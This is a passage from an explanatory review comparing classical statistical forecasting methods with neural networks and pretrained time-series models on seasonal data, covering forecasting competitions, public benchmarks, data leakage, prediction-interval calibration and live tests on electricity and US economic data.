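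Combinations of decision trees and neural networks won two contests in 2018. The first covered daily grocery sales at Corporación Favorita, a chain in Ecuador, over a 16-day horizon. Its winner used at most five months of history and ignored the yearly pattern, which probably lost little accuracy because the horizon was so short. The second covered daily visitors to Japanese restaurants. Its test period included Golden Week, a cluster of public holidays that appeared only once in the training data. Several teams improved their forecasts by relabelling holidays as Saturdays, which let them use the weekly pattern where yearly data was scarce. A Kalman filter finished 33rd in that contest, only 2.4% behind the winner.

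### What the winners had to work with

| Contest | Series | History per series | Outside variables | Winner | Closest classical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, monthly part | 1,428 | 4 to 10.5 years | None | Theta (all series) | Won |
| CIF 2016, monthly | 72 | 2 to 9 years | None | LSTMs with ETS | ETS, error 10% higher |
| M4 | 100,000 | 42 months or more if monthly | None | ES-RNN | Median of four models, 3% higher |
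| Walmart 2014, weekly | 3,331 | 2.75 years | Little use | Classical mixture | Won |
| Rossmann, daily | 1,115 | 2.6 years | Promotions, holidays | Trees | None without trees near the top |
| Wikipedia, daily | About 145,000 | 2.7 years | None of use | Recurrent networks | Kalman filter and medians, 6% higher |
| Favorita, daily | About 210,000 | 4.6 years | Promotions, holidays | Trees and networks | None described near the top |
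| Restaurants, daily | 821 | 1.3 years | Reservations, holidays | Trees and networks | Kalman filter, 2.4% higher |
| M5, daily | 42,840 | 5.3 years | Prices, events | Trees | Exponential smoothing, 29% higher |

Where entrants had only past values, as in M3, M4 and effectively the Wikipedia contest, the best classical entry won or came within 6% of the winner. The only exception is CIF 2016, which had 72 series. Winners beat classical models by the most in retail contests that included data on prices, promotions or events. Those results do not show that trees or networks extend a seasonal pattern better than ETS, because most of the classical models did not use the additional data that the winners used.

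The number of related series matters too. The Walmart stores sold the same kinds of product over the same dates, so their seasonal patterns were much alike. Even the classical method that won the 2014 contest used this similarity, by cleaning all the stores' data together. The M4 series were mostly unrelated, but there were enough of them to train a shared network, and ES-RNN gave each series its own seasonal factors.

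The daily contests provided few yearly cycles but many weekly ones. The restaurant data covered 1.3 years, so a classical model of one restaurant had a single yearly cycle to learn from, while a shared model could use 821 examples of the same Golden Week. M5's five years of daily data contain more than 270 weekly cycles, which is plenty for exponential smoothing and helps to explain why it was so hard to beat in that contest.

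Bojer and Meldgaard point to irregular demand as another condition that favours machine learning. In four of the six Kaggle contests, more than 98% of series had some days with no sales or visits, compared with about 16% in the 2014 Walmart contest, which classical methods won. The contests' dates complicate this comparison, because XGBoost, the tree program the Rossmann winner used, did not exist when the 2014 contest closed. It is unclear whether trees would win that contest today.

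### Objections to the contests

Each series in M4 had only one test window, and Castle and colleagues showed on yearly series that a different window can change the ranking. The two leading methods in their M3 test were less than 1% apart, so such close rankings mean little. ES-RNN's 9% lead over ARIMA in M4 is safer, especially since the series ended at different dates and a single unusual year could not affect them all. Relying on one window is a more serious problem in M5, where every series had the same test period, 23 May to 19 June 2016. Those 28 days contain four weekly cycles but only one month of the yearly cycle, and no Christmas or Thanksgiving. M5 is therefore good evidence on weekly seasonality in early summer but weak evidence on yearly seasonality.

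Critics also said that M4 had the wrong mix of series. Yearly, quarterly and monthly data made up 95% of it, while businesses increasingly forecast daily and hourly data with known prices and holidays. Fry and Brundage (2019) wrote in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* that the contest differed from the problems they worked on at Google. Bojer and Meldgaard compared M4's series with Kaggle's on features such as noisiness and seasonal strength, and found that M4 contained series like Kaggle's, but too few. Separate scores for each frequency partly address this criticism, because a reader with hourly data can look at the hourly results alone, but those cover only 414 series.

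M5 provided the daily data with outside variables that people had asked for, but critics then questioned how typical Walmart, the source of the data, is. Kolassa notes that Walmart keeps its prices steadily low and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier for exponential smoothing to forecast. In reply, *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* compares the M5 series with those of Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain and finds only minor differences. That comparison covers the general shape of the sales series, but does not test how much accuracy exponential smoothing would lose at a shop where a promotion triples sales for a week.

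Contest results also depend on the entrants' skill and effort. Most M5 teams submitted only once, so the 92.5% that failed to beat exponential smoothing probably include people who lost interest. Kolassa argues that the failure rate is still informative because it shows that beating exponential smoothing takes more than combining standard machine learning tools. The six pure machine learning entries that failed in M4 were also too few to show everything that networks could do. N-BEATS, a pure network, outscored the M4 winner a year later, though by then the outcomes were public.

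Winners' margins probably overstate somewhat how much better their methods are, because the best of 5,507 entries is likely to be lucky as well as good. Kolassa adds that a public leaderboard rewards risky forecasts, because teams care much more about reaching the top ten than about finishing 20th rather than 50th. Information about the methods is also incomplete, because the M5 organisers could obtain descriptions from only 17 of the top 50 teams. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the success of boosted trees in general, because they had already featured in the winning entries of three Kaggle contests before M5.

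## Tests on published data

Once a competition ends, anyone can download its series and test a new model on them. Researchers have compared most neural networks developed since M4 with the classical models on competition data or on larger collections of public datasets. These tests are less strict than a competition, but they cover more kinds of seasonal data and include models developed after the competitions.

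### The M3 series in 2018 and 2022

In 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared eight statistical methods with ten machine learning methods on the 1,045 monthly M3 series that have more than 80 observations. The statistical methods were clearly more accurate. For forecasts one month ahead, the best machine learning method, a Bayesian neural network, beat only one statistical method, Naive2. The result was the same for 18-month forecasts scored by sMAPE. The researchers fitted each network to a single series, where variance reduces the accuracy of flexible models most.

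Four years later, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, added four global networks to the same test: DeepAR, a feed-forward network, a transformer and WaveNet. They trained 50 copies of each from different random starting weights and took the median forecast for each network and across all 200 copies. The table gives the mean sMAPE in percent and the time needed to train the models and forecast all 1,045 series.

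| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All 18 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 9.55 | 11.03 | 15.36 | 11.98 | 44 minutes |
| ETS | 9.09 | 10.68 | 13.72 | 11.17 | 34 minutes |
| Median of ETS and ARIMA | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 | 10.97 | 78 minutes |
| Bayesian network, one per series | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 12.09 | 47 minutes |
| 50 DeepAR networks | 9.23 | 10.91 | 13.60 | 11.25 | 6.3 days |
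| 200 networks of four types | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 | 10.41 | 14.4 days |

None of the four network types beat ETS over the full 18 months, even when the forecast was the median of 50 copies of the network. Only the combination of all four types did, and its error was lower than that of the median of ETS and ARIMA by 5% on sMAPE and 2% on MASE.

The 200 networks had an error 8% higher than the classical pair for the first month and 8% lower for the eighteenth. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that this was because the models were trained to minimise different errors. ETS and ARIMA are fitted to minimise one-step errors, and reach longer horizons by applying the same equations repeatedly. The networks were trained on the error over all 18 months at once. To test this explanation, the researchers fitted an exponential smoothing model with a trend, once to minimise one-step errors and once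 to minimise the average error over 18 steps. The second version was less accurate for the first months and more accurate for the last ones. So part of the networks' advantage at long horizons comes from a training target that a classical model could also use.

The 14 days do not include the search for good settings, such as the number of layers, which took another 7,289 hours of computing. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computing.

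On all 1,428 monthly M3 series, the 200 networks had an error of 13.07%, against 13.83% for the classical pair. On the 756 quarterly series, the errors were 8.79% and 9.50%. The best classical methods came closer to the networks. Theta, the winner in 2000, had an error of 8.96% on the quarterly series, and a statistical method from 2019 had an error of 13.43% on the monthly series. When the researchers added a second test period, the networks again beat the classical pair, by 7% over all the series.

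Oreshkin and colleagues had also tested N-BEATS on M3, where its errors were 13.11% on monthly data and 8.84% on quarterly data. These were almost the same as the errors of the 200 networks, and N-BEATS too is a median of many networks. On M4, its OWA was about 3% lower than that of ES-RNN, the contest winner. By the early 2020s, large ensembles of global networks could beat good classical combinations on monthly and quarterly data by a few percent, at a cost most companies would not have paid.

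### Linear models against transformers

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared early transformer forecasting models with very simple linear models on long-horizon data. The linear models used a single layer of weighted sums, with a separate set of weights for each future step, and they matched or beat the transformers.

The result makes sense for strongly periodic data. To forecast hourly electricity demand 30 hours ahead, a linear model can put a large weight on the value from 18 hours before the forecast origin, which falls at the same time of day as the target hour. If the daily pattern is stable, attention can add little to this forecast. The data also contain many cycles to learn from. One hourly dataset from this group, with measurements from electricity transformers, has 17,420 observations per series, or about 726 days.

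Makridakis and colleagues fitted a single linear equation, using 18 past values, across the monthly M3 series. Its sMAPE was 17.57%, worse than Naive2's 16.89%. The M3 series are mostly unrelated, so one set of weights fits their seasonal patterns poorly.

The 2023 finding therefore applies to a particular kind of data, and the benchmark behind it was narrow, with nine datasets that researchers turn into 36 tasks by varying the horizon. Shchur and colleagues note that critics have faulted the benchmark for including too many similar datasets and for its impractical tasks. The finding still showed that a complicated network can lose to a weighted sum, which comparisons among transformers alone could not have revealed.

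### fev-bench

Broader collections have since replaced single datasets. In 2021, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues published the Monash archive, which contains 42 datasets from many fields. Its standard baselines include TBATS, and many later benchmarks reuse its data.

fev-bench, in its version of February 2026, draws on the Monash archive and other sources for 100 tasks built from 96 datasets. Shchur and colleagues chose a horizon suited to each task, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand and 28 for daily sales, and tested at up to 20 forecast origins. They compared pretrained models, used without further training, with automatic classical ones. The strongest classical entry uses the four-model recipe that came sixth in M4.

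The skill scores in the table use seasonal naive as the baseline. The win rate is the chance that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task.

| Model | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE | Skill, quantile loss | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 88.1% | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 75.1% | 30.2% | 42.2% | 0 |
| TiRex | 76.9% | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0 |
| Combination of four classical models | 48.5% | 15.7% | 20.2% | 11 |
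| AutoARIMA | 36.7% | 11.2% | 20.6% | 10 |
| AutoTheta | 34.9% | 11.0% | 5.5% | 0 |
| AutoETS | 33.2% | 2.3% | −26.8% | 3 |
| Seasonal naive | 21.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

TiRex's MASE was on average about 17% lower than the classical combination's, and Chronos-2's was about 23% lower. These gaps are much larger than any between a neural network and a good classical combination on M3 or M4.

Chronos-2 used outside variables that change over time, such as promotions or weather, in the 42 tasks that include them, and it also drew on related series in the same batch. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 forecast each series only from its own past, as the classical models did, so their 30% is a better figure for univariate forecasting than Chronos-2's.

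The classical combination did not finish 11 tasks within the six-hour limit, so the benchmark gave it seasonal naive's score on each. If it had done as well on those 11 tasks as on the other 89, its skill score would be about 17.5% instead of 15.7%. To reach TiRex's 30%, it would have had to cut seasonal naive's error by 82% on each of the 11.

Other choices probably reduced the classical models' accuracy more. To save time, the researchers gave them only the last 1,000 observations of each series and did not allow seasonal periods above 200. For hourly data, 1,000 observations cover six weeks, which is too short to estimate a yearly pattern. Chronos-2 can read 8,192 observations, almost a year. The limit on the period rules out the daily cycle in the 13 of 96 datasets recorded every five minutes (288 steps) or every minute (1,440 steps). Each model in the combination handles only one seasonal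 cycle, although hourly demand usually has a daily and a weekly one. TBATS was built for data with several cycles, but it is not among the baselines. fev-bench therefore shows that pretrained models beat the usual automatic methods on hourly data, but not by how much they would beat a classical model designed for such data.

Of the datasets, 46 are hourly or more frequent, 19 are daily and 16 are weekly, but only 7 are monthly and 4 are quarterly. Averages over all frequencies are therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model forecasts monthly sales.

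All the researchers work at Amazon, which makes Chronos, and two of them, Ansari and Shchur, are the first two names on the Chronos-2 paper. This is a reason for caution about Chronos-2's lead over other networks, particularly as nearly half the tasks have outside variables, which suit it. Their affiliation does not explain the gap between networks and classical models, since TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 come from other organisations and are also far ahead of the combination.

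Shchur and colleagues resampled the tasks to test how stable the ranking is. Chronos-2's lead held up, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily have ranked in the opposite order. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than this method suggests, because it treats the tasks as independent and some of them are related. For example, the electricity-transformer dataset appears at four frequencies, and 15 tasks come from one collection of cloud-computing measurements.

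### GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval is the public leaderboard with the most entries. Its 97 test configurations, each a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon, cover ten frequencies and about 144,000 series, according to *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026). The software company Salesforce runs the leaderboard and also makes the pretrained model Moirai.

Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* initially ranked PatchTST, a transformer trained on each dataset separately, first overall, with the largest pretrained Moirai model second, although Moirai did better on univariate data. Pretrained models have since taken the top places on the leaderboard. Among released models that forecast without further training, TimesFM-3 leads with a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.4557, according to *t0* (2026), a paper on another pretrained model. CRPS resembles the quantile loss averaged over all quantile levels,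 and lower is better. In its announcement, *TimesFM-3*, Google Research also claims first place for the model among pretrained models on fev-bench and on a third benchmark, TIME.

TimesFM-3 has a large margin over seasonal naive, but the margin shrinks as the horizon lengthens. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides GIFT-Eval's series by eight kinds of structure. TimesFM-3's error was 30% to 49% below seasonal naive's on short horizons, depending on the structure, and 20% to 38% below on medium horizons, where Chronos-2 beat TimesFM-3 on some structures.

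Combinations of models have ranked at the very top of the board, as they often did in the M competitions. The company Racine.ai says that *RacineCast-1* came first on the board of 7 July 2026. It is a weighted average of four public pretrained models, with 75% of the weight on two versions of one model family, Toto 2.0. *TW3Cast* (2026) describes another approach, in which a router passes each series to one of several lightly retrained networks. The paper counted 129 complete entries on the board on 14 September 2026.

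GIFT-Eval has so many entries that small differences in rank are not meaningful. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) calculates that two entries must be about 6.8 places apart in average rank before the benchmark can distinguish them, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.91 apart. The threshold is this large because the 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets. Four of these supply eight configurations each, so a model that suits one of them benefits in all eight. The leaderboard can show that the best pretrained models beat seasonal naive, but not which of the top few is best.

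### M4 rescored with current models

fev-bench and GIFT-Eval contain little monthly data, and neither compares pretrained models with the best M4 entries. Ebrahim and colleagues did this on 1,000 monthly M4 series. They used the contest's own 18-month test period and the forecasts that the M4 entrants had submitted in 2018. All 1,000 series have at least 120 months of history, and half have more than 281.

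The first column of numbers gives the OWA with the full history. The others give the MASE when each model uses the last 24 months, the last 48 months, or the full history.

| Method | OWA, full history | MASE, 24 months | MASE, 48 months | MASE, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (2nd in M4) | 0.831 | – | – | 0.889 |
| ES-RNN (1st in M4) | 0.848 | – | – | 0.907 |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
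| Median of four classical models (6th in M4) | 0.858 | – | – | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| AutoETS | 0.900 | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With the full history, four M4 entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model. The sixth-placed entry, which uses the same method as the combination in fev-bench, tied with the best pretrained model. These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. In the researchers' ranking test, ten of the 22 methods, including the classical mean and all three networks in the table, were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The M4 entries' scores on these 1,000 series also differ from their scores on all monthly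 series by up to 0.03, which is as large as most of the gaps between methods.

Ebrahim and colleagues got the same result in a second test, in which they forecast each series from up to three origins a year apart, making 2,932 forecasts in all. TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.914, compared with 0.923 for AutoARIMA and 0.907 for the classical mean. TimesFM-3 beat AutoARIMA on 52.6% of the series, which is not significantly more than half. It was clearly better than Theta, ETS and seasonal naive.

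The pretrained models were more accurate than the classical ones when history was short. With 24 months, TiRex's error was 6% below the classical mean's and 13% below AutoARIMA's. With 48 months, the classical mean had caught up. In the simulations, the automatic classical models were also weakest with two yearly cycles, when they hardly ever selected a seasonal model. Short history hurt them much less on M4. AutoARIMA's error there was 10% lower than seasonal naive's, but on simulated SARIMA data of the same length it was more than twice as high. M4's monthly series have stronger trends than the simulated ones, so a model that captures the trend but misses the season can still beat seasonal naive, which repeats the season but ignores the trend.

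M4 data may have leaked into the pretrained models' training data, but that would make them look more accurate than they are, so it cannot explain why they did not win.

The same classical approach is level with the best networks on M4 and about 17% to 23% behind them on fev-bench. The most likely explanation is that the datasets differ. Automatic ETS and ARIMA were designed for long monthly series, which have one seasonal cycle of 12 steps. fev-bench consists mostly of hourly, daily and weekly series, often with several seasonal cycles, and it limited how much history the classical models could use. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested the same models across frequencies with the same amount of history.

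### Are the classical baselines too weak?

Christoph Bergmeir, who co-wrote several of the studies of global networks described above, argued in 2024 that pretrained models were "not (yet) as good as hoped". The main complaint, as Hyndman summarises it in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), is that papers often compare a new network with untuned classical methods, or with single models when the established benchmark is a combination. Some leave out classical methods altogether. Hyndman concludes that pretrained models have changed how people produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to improve accuracy in general.

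GIFT-Eval's own classical baselines are two naive rules and automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta, with no combinations of them, and stronger statistical methods exist. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* reports that its method, a statistical model that learns its assumptions from earlier stretches of the data, ranked above all five and above four of the eight neural baselines.

fev-bench answers part of it. Shchur and colleagues did include a combination, and one with a good competition record, and the networks still beat it by a wide margin. That rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that the networks win only because their opponents are single models. The shortened history, the limit on the seasonal period and the absence of TBATS leave a narrower version standing for high-frequency data. On long monthly series, where Ebrahim and colleagues used strong opponents, the advantage disappeared.

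Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Amazon, Google and Salesforce built the networks they report on and Hyndman wrote much of the software behind the classical baselines. Whichever side is right, Hyndman advises organisations to run a rolling-origin test on their own data and include a properly built classical combination, because an average over many fields can hide a poor result on the kind of series they need to forecast.

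### Prediction intervals on real data

Pretrained models lead classical ones by more on quantile forecasts than on point forecasts. On fev-bench, TiRex's quantile loss was 28% lower than the classical combination's, and its MASE was 17% lower. AutoETS was worse than seasonal naive. However, quantile loss rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score well with intervals that are too narrow.

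In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five pretrained models, ARIMA and N-BEATS on six datasets, including hourly counts of product reviews, daily Walmart sales, daily crime reports and monthly patent numbers. They measured the calibration of the intervals separately from accuracy. For each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, they compared the level with the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast, then averaged the gaps. For example, if 84% of outcomes fall below the 0.9 quantile and 14% below the 0.1 quantile, the gaps are 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.05.

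The pretrained models' average gap was close to 0.05 or below on every dataset except the patents, where all the models were overconfident. ARIMA and N-BEATS generally had larger gaps, and their intervals were too wide. ARIMA's wide intervals are surprising because classical intervals are usually too narrow. ARIMA assumes a normal distribution, so a few extreme values may have widened its intervals, as the sudden jumps did in the simulations. Indirect support comes from the pretrained models, whose intervals also became too wide when the researchers gave them new output layers that forecast a normal distribution. This did not happen with other output layers, including one that allows for more extreme values.

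The pretrained models that had to forecast in blocks did worse on long horizons. A network that produces 64 steps at a time must use its first 64 forecasts as input to reach step 128. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed back only point forecasts, so the forecast for the second block does not account for the uncertainty in the first. In these tests, all the models that forecast in blocks were overconfident. With one method and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the prediction intervals often contained over 15 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have. TiRex and YingLong, which do not feed forecasts back, were better calibrated and faster.

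Prediction intervals that are too wide for tomorrow and too narrow for next week can look right when averaged over all horizons. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained models on 55 GIFT-Eval configurations and measured calibration error both for each step ahead and for all steps pooled. The step-by-step errors were 40% larger on average than the pooled errors. They were 0.080 instead of 0.050 for TiRex, and 0.092 instead of 0.064 for Chronos-2. The worst model was Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained 40% of the outcomes.

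Errors can also depend on the size of the forecast. When a small Moirai model forecast pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile instead of the expected 10%, so the lower end of its range was unreliable during peaks despite good results on average.

A user can correct some of this miscalibration without retraining. If only 84% of past outcomes fell below the model's 0.9 quantile and 90% fell below its 0.95 quantile, the user can treat the 0.95 quantile as the 0.9 quantile from then on. On daily traffic data from Seattle, this kind of relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across the models, it cut the pooled gap by 37% but the step-by-step gap by only 19%, because the same correction applies to every horizon and so can't both narrow tomorrow's intervals and widen next week's.

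That study has no classical models in its main comparison, but the M4 rescoring does. On the 1,000 monthly series, the 80% intervals were all close to their target, containing 80% of outcomes for TiRex, 79% for the classical mean, 78% for AutoARIMA and Chronos-2, and 76% for TimesFM-3. On an interval score that also penalizes wide intervals, where lower is better, TiRex had 4.40, TimesFM-3 4.54, the classical mean 4.76 and AutoARIMA 4.91. The networks' intervals were therefore somewhat more useful, although their point forecasts had no advantage on these data.

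### Running time and licences

In 2022, the networks needed two weeks of computing and the classical pair little more than an hour. Pretraining has reversed this for the user, because the developer has already done the training. Ebrahim and colleagues timed the models on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations. At their speeds, 10,000 such series would take AutoARIMA about 6.6 hours on one processor core, AutoETS 18 minutes and Theta a minute and a half. TimesFM-3 would need about four minutes on a consumer graphics card, or eight on an ordinary processor with 12 threads. Its weights occupy about 1.3 GB of memory, whereas a classical model stores a few numbers per series. Hyndman adds the costs of hosting and of depending on a supplier, which benchmarks rarely report. A licence can also rule out a model, however accurate it is. Google released TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only,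 so a shop cannot use them to plan its stock without a separate agreement. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

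## Forecasts of data newer than the models

Tests on published data can overstate the accuracy of pretrained models, because developers often train them on the same public archives that testers use. Simulated series avoid this leakage but lack the holidays, policy changes and epidemics that disturb real seasonal patterns. Real data recorded after a model's training include such events, and the model cannot have memorised the values.

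### How test data get into training data

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct leakage, in which the training data include some of the test data, from indirect leakage, which comes through related series.

The researchers traced the data behind 22 pretrained models published up to January 2026 to see how common direct overlap could be. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6%, about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The Australian Electricity Demand dataset, for example, was training data for Lag-Llama and test data for Chronos and TimesFM, so comparing the three on it would be unfair.

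Overlaps are also hard to spot because archives rename and rescale the data they copy. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in some collections and "ECL" in others, and a subset of the Australian demand data is distributed with every value divided by 1,000. Chronos's training data include solar output from all US states, while GIFT-Eval tests models on solar output from Alabama, taken from another archive. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the connection and left the solar data out as a precaution.

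The best-known estimate of the effect comes from GIFT-Eval, which trained a version of Moirai on no test data and compared it with an older version whose training data had contained 0.1% of the test data. The older model's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the outcome, was 8 percentage points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. Because the newer model's errors were large, these gaps are reductions of about 9%, 20% and 23%. Larger networks gained more from the test data, with an average of 34 points for the largest Moirai and 4 for the smallest.

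These figures are rough. The two versions of Moirai were trained on different data overall, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Meyer and colleagues' averages cover only four combinations of dataset and frequency. Some of the numbers printed for hourly Seattle traffic also appear under another dataset, shifted by one horizon, which looks like a copying error.

### Related series from the same period

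Indirect leakage can also have a large effect. In an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), which Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast ridership on Madrid's metro after training only on other transport series, such as buses and trains. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped at the start of the metro test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the data continued through the test period. The regular weekly cycle probably explains little of this gain, because it is visible in the metro's own past. The other series add information about departures from the cycle, such as days when fewer people travelled by any route.

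Almost every training series in the Madrid test was closely related to the metro. Meyer and colleagues also tested a case with fewer related series, the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. The index data stopped in December 2019 for one version and ran through 2020 for the other. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020, an index neither had trained on.

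Up to 1 May, the version trained with the 2020 data had an average error of 190 points, compared with 217 for the version without it, and was more accurate in eight of ten training runs. For the rest of the year the two were equally accurate. The leaked values made up about 1,600 of the 205,000 training observations. However, one of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which covers the same US market as the S&P 500, so at least one leaked series was closely related to it.

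Researchers disagree about whether training on the hourly version of a series and testing on the daily version counts as leakage. Shchur and colleagues and the developers of TiRex treat the two versions as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues do not, because the versions rise and fall together and a large model is supposed to recognise a trend or season at any frequency.

No one yet knows how much leakage inflates a particular leaderboard score. Meyer and colleagues note that direct overlap between training and test data has made a significant difference in isolated cases, and that the effect of training large models on series related to the test data remains largely unknown. They propose letting developers train on any data, but testing every model only on values newer than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Datasets that no model has trained on protect against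 leakage only temporarily, since developers can add them to the next model's training data.

### Forecasts registered before the outcome

*TS-Arena* (2026), from the same group at Paderborn University, describes a platform that follows this rule by collecting forecasts before the actual values exist. The platform runs in rounds and uses data on electricity prices, consumption and generation from Germany, Finland and the United States.

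1. The platform opens a round and gives every participant the latest 1,000 observations of each series.
2. Participants submit forecasts for the next day of quarter-hourly data or the next three days of hourly data.
3. Registration closes before the next observation arrives, which leaves at most 15 minutes or an hour, and the platform rejects late entries.
4. Once all the outcomes are in, the platform calculates the MASE.

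The researchers replayed 2025 so that they could start with a full year of results. They had not registered these forecasts in advance, but they admitted each pretrained model only from its public release date, so it could not have been trained on the outcomes it was forecasting. Chronos-2, for example, joined on 17 October. The researchers knew the outcomes when they chose which models to include, but they limited their own influence by running each model with its developers' recommended settings. The replay covered 186 series, more than 5,000 rounds and about 3.9 million test values.

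TiRex had a mean MASE of 0.682, Chronos-2 had 0.732 and seasonal naive had 0.975. These averages cover different parts of the year, because TiRex was scored in 3,319 rounds, Chronos-2 in 1,488 and seasonal naive in 5,105. *TS-Arena* therefore also reports Elo ratings, which compare two models only on rounds they both entered and count the lower error as a win. Chronos-2 scored 1,289, TiRex 1,270 and seasonal naive 922. The uncertainty ranges of Chronos-2 and TiRex overlap almost completely. On the usual chess Elo scale, TiRex's lead over seasonal naive corresponds to winning nearly nine rounds in ten.

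Chronos-Bolt came out in November 2024 and was included in almost every round, so its scores are directly comparable with seasonal naive's. The table gives the mean MASE of its base version on the series from SMARD, the German regulator's electricity platform.

| Series | Horizon | Seasonal naive | Chronos-Bolt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, quarter-hourly | 1 day | 0.643 | 0.259 | 60% |
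| Consumption, hourly | 3 days | 0.669 | 0.243 | 64% |
| Prices, quarter-hourly | 1 day | 0.930 | 0.747 | 20% |
| Prices, hourly | 3 days | 0.920 | 0.688 | 25% |
| Generation, quarter-hourly | 1 day | 1.290 | 0.969 | 25% |
| Generation, hourly | 3 days | 0.925 | 0.887 | 4% |

The network gained most on consumption, which follows people's daily and weekly routines. Seasonal naive can repeat only one of these cycles. If it repeats the previous day, it forecasts Monday's demand from Sunday's. Wind and solar generation depend on the weather, and past output is little help in predicting the wind three days ahead, so the network had less of a pattern to learn. The researchers left out power from coal and natural gas, which is often zero for long stretches and then jumps.

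The replay included no SARIMA, ETS or TBATS models. Its only statistical entries were simple rules such as seasonal naive and moving averages. The live platform's statistical entries were also simple rules in July 2026, when TS-Arena's *Models* page listed naive, seasonal naive, a simple moving average and a seasonal average. The results therefore show that pretrained networks clearly beat simple rules on new electricity data, but not whether they beat a well-chosen classical model. That cannot be assumed, because on M4's hourly series a classical method with daily and weekly cycles was slightly more accurate than the hybrid that won the contest.

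A classical model could still enter TS-Arena, which accepts forecasts from outside organisations. TS-Arena ranks a model after four weeks of results if it has complete forecasts for at least half of the tasks since it joined. The 1,000 observations would restrict a classical model, though. They cover six weeks of hourly data, which is enough for TBATS to estimate a daily and a weekly season, but only ten days of quarter-hourly data, which include just one full weekly cycle.

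### US economic data from 2025 and 2026

Ebrahim and colleagues included strong classical models in a test on recent data. They took 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of US economic indicators, and gave each method the 240 months up to December 2024 to forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026.

| Method | Mean MASE |
|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 |
| TiRex | 0.556 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.556 |
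| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 |

The differences among these four methods were not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than seasonal naive, but not significantly different from any other method. A few series raised its average MASE. For example, after short-term interest rates were cut in 2024, it forecast that they would keep falling much further than they did. Its median MASE was 0.426, close to AutoARIMA's 0.411.

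This test protects less strictly against leakage than TS-Arena. TimesFM-3 came out on 31 August 2026, after the last month it had to forecast, so ruling out leakage depends on its developers' account of the training data. Its Wikipedia data end in November 2023 and its Google search data in 2022. TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the test period. When the researchers scored only the months from November 2025 on, after both releases, AutoARIMA was still first, with a MASE of 0.722. TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks. If any pretrained model benefited from leakage, the benefit was too small to put it ahead of AutoARIMA.

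The test is less informative about seasonality because US agencies remove the seasonal pattern from most of these series, including payroll employment and industrial production, before publishing them. The published series mostly show trend, which seasonal naive ignores. The result is therefore good evidence that automatic ARIMA can match pretrained networks on trending monthly data, but weak evidence about seasonal data such as monthly sales with a December peak. All 101 series also share one forecast origin, so a single change in economic policy could affect many of them at once.

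### Why electricity and economic data give different verdicts

Pretrained networks beat seasonal naive in both tests, so the two conflict less than their headline results suggest. The networks showed no advantage in the economic test because it also included AutoARIMA and a combination of classical models. Stronger baselines would probably have narrowed the networks' lead in TS-Arena too, but perhaps not eliminated it, since TiRex was well ahead of AutoARIMA on fev-bench.

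The electricity and economic data also differ. The shape of a working day is similar in many places, so a network trained on thousands of electricity series can recognise it from ten days of quarter-hourly data, while an ARIMA model has to estimate its coefficients from those ten days alone. Each economic series has 20 years of history, and differencing with a drift term already describes much of a smooth trend, so a network can add little from other series.

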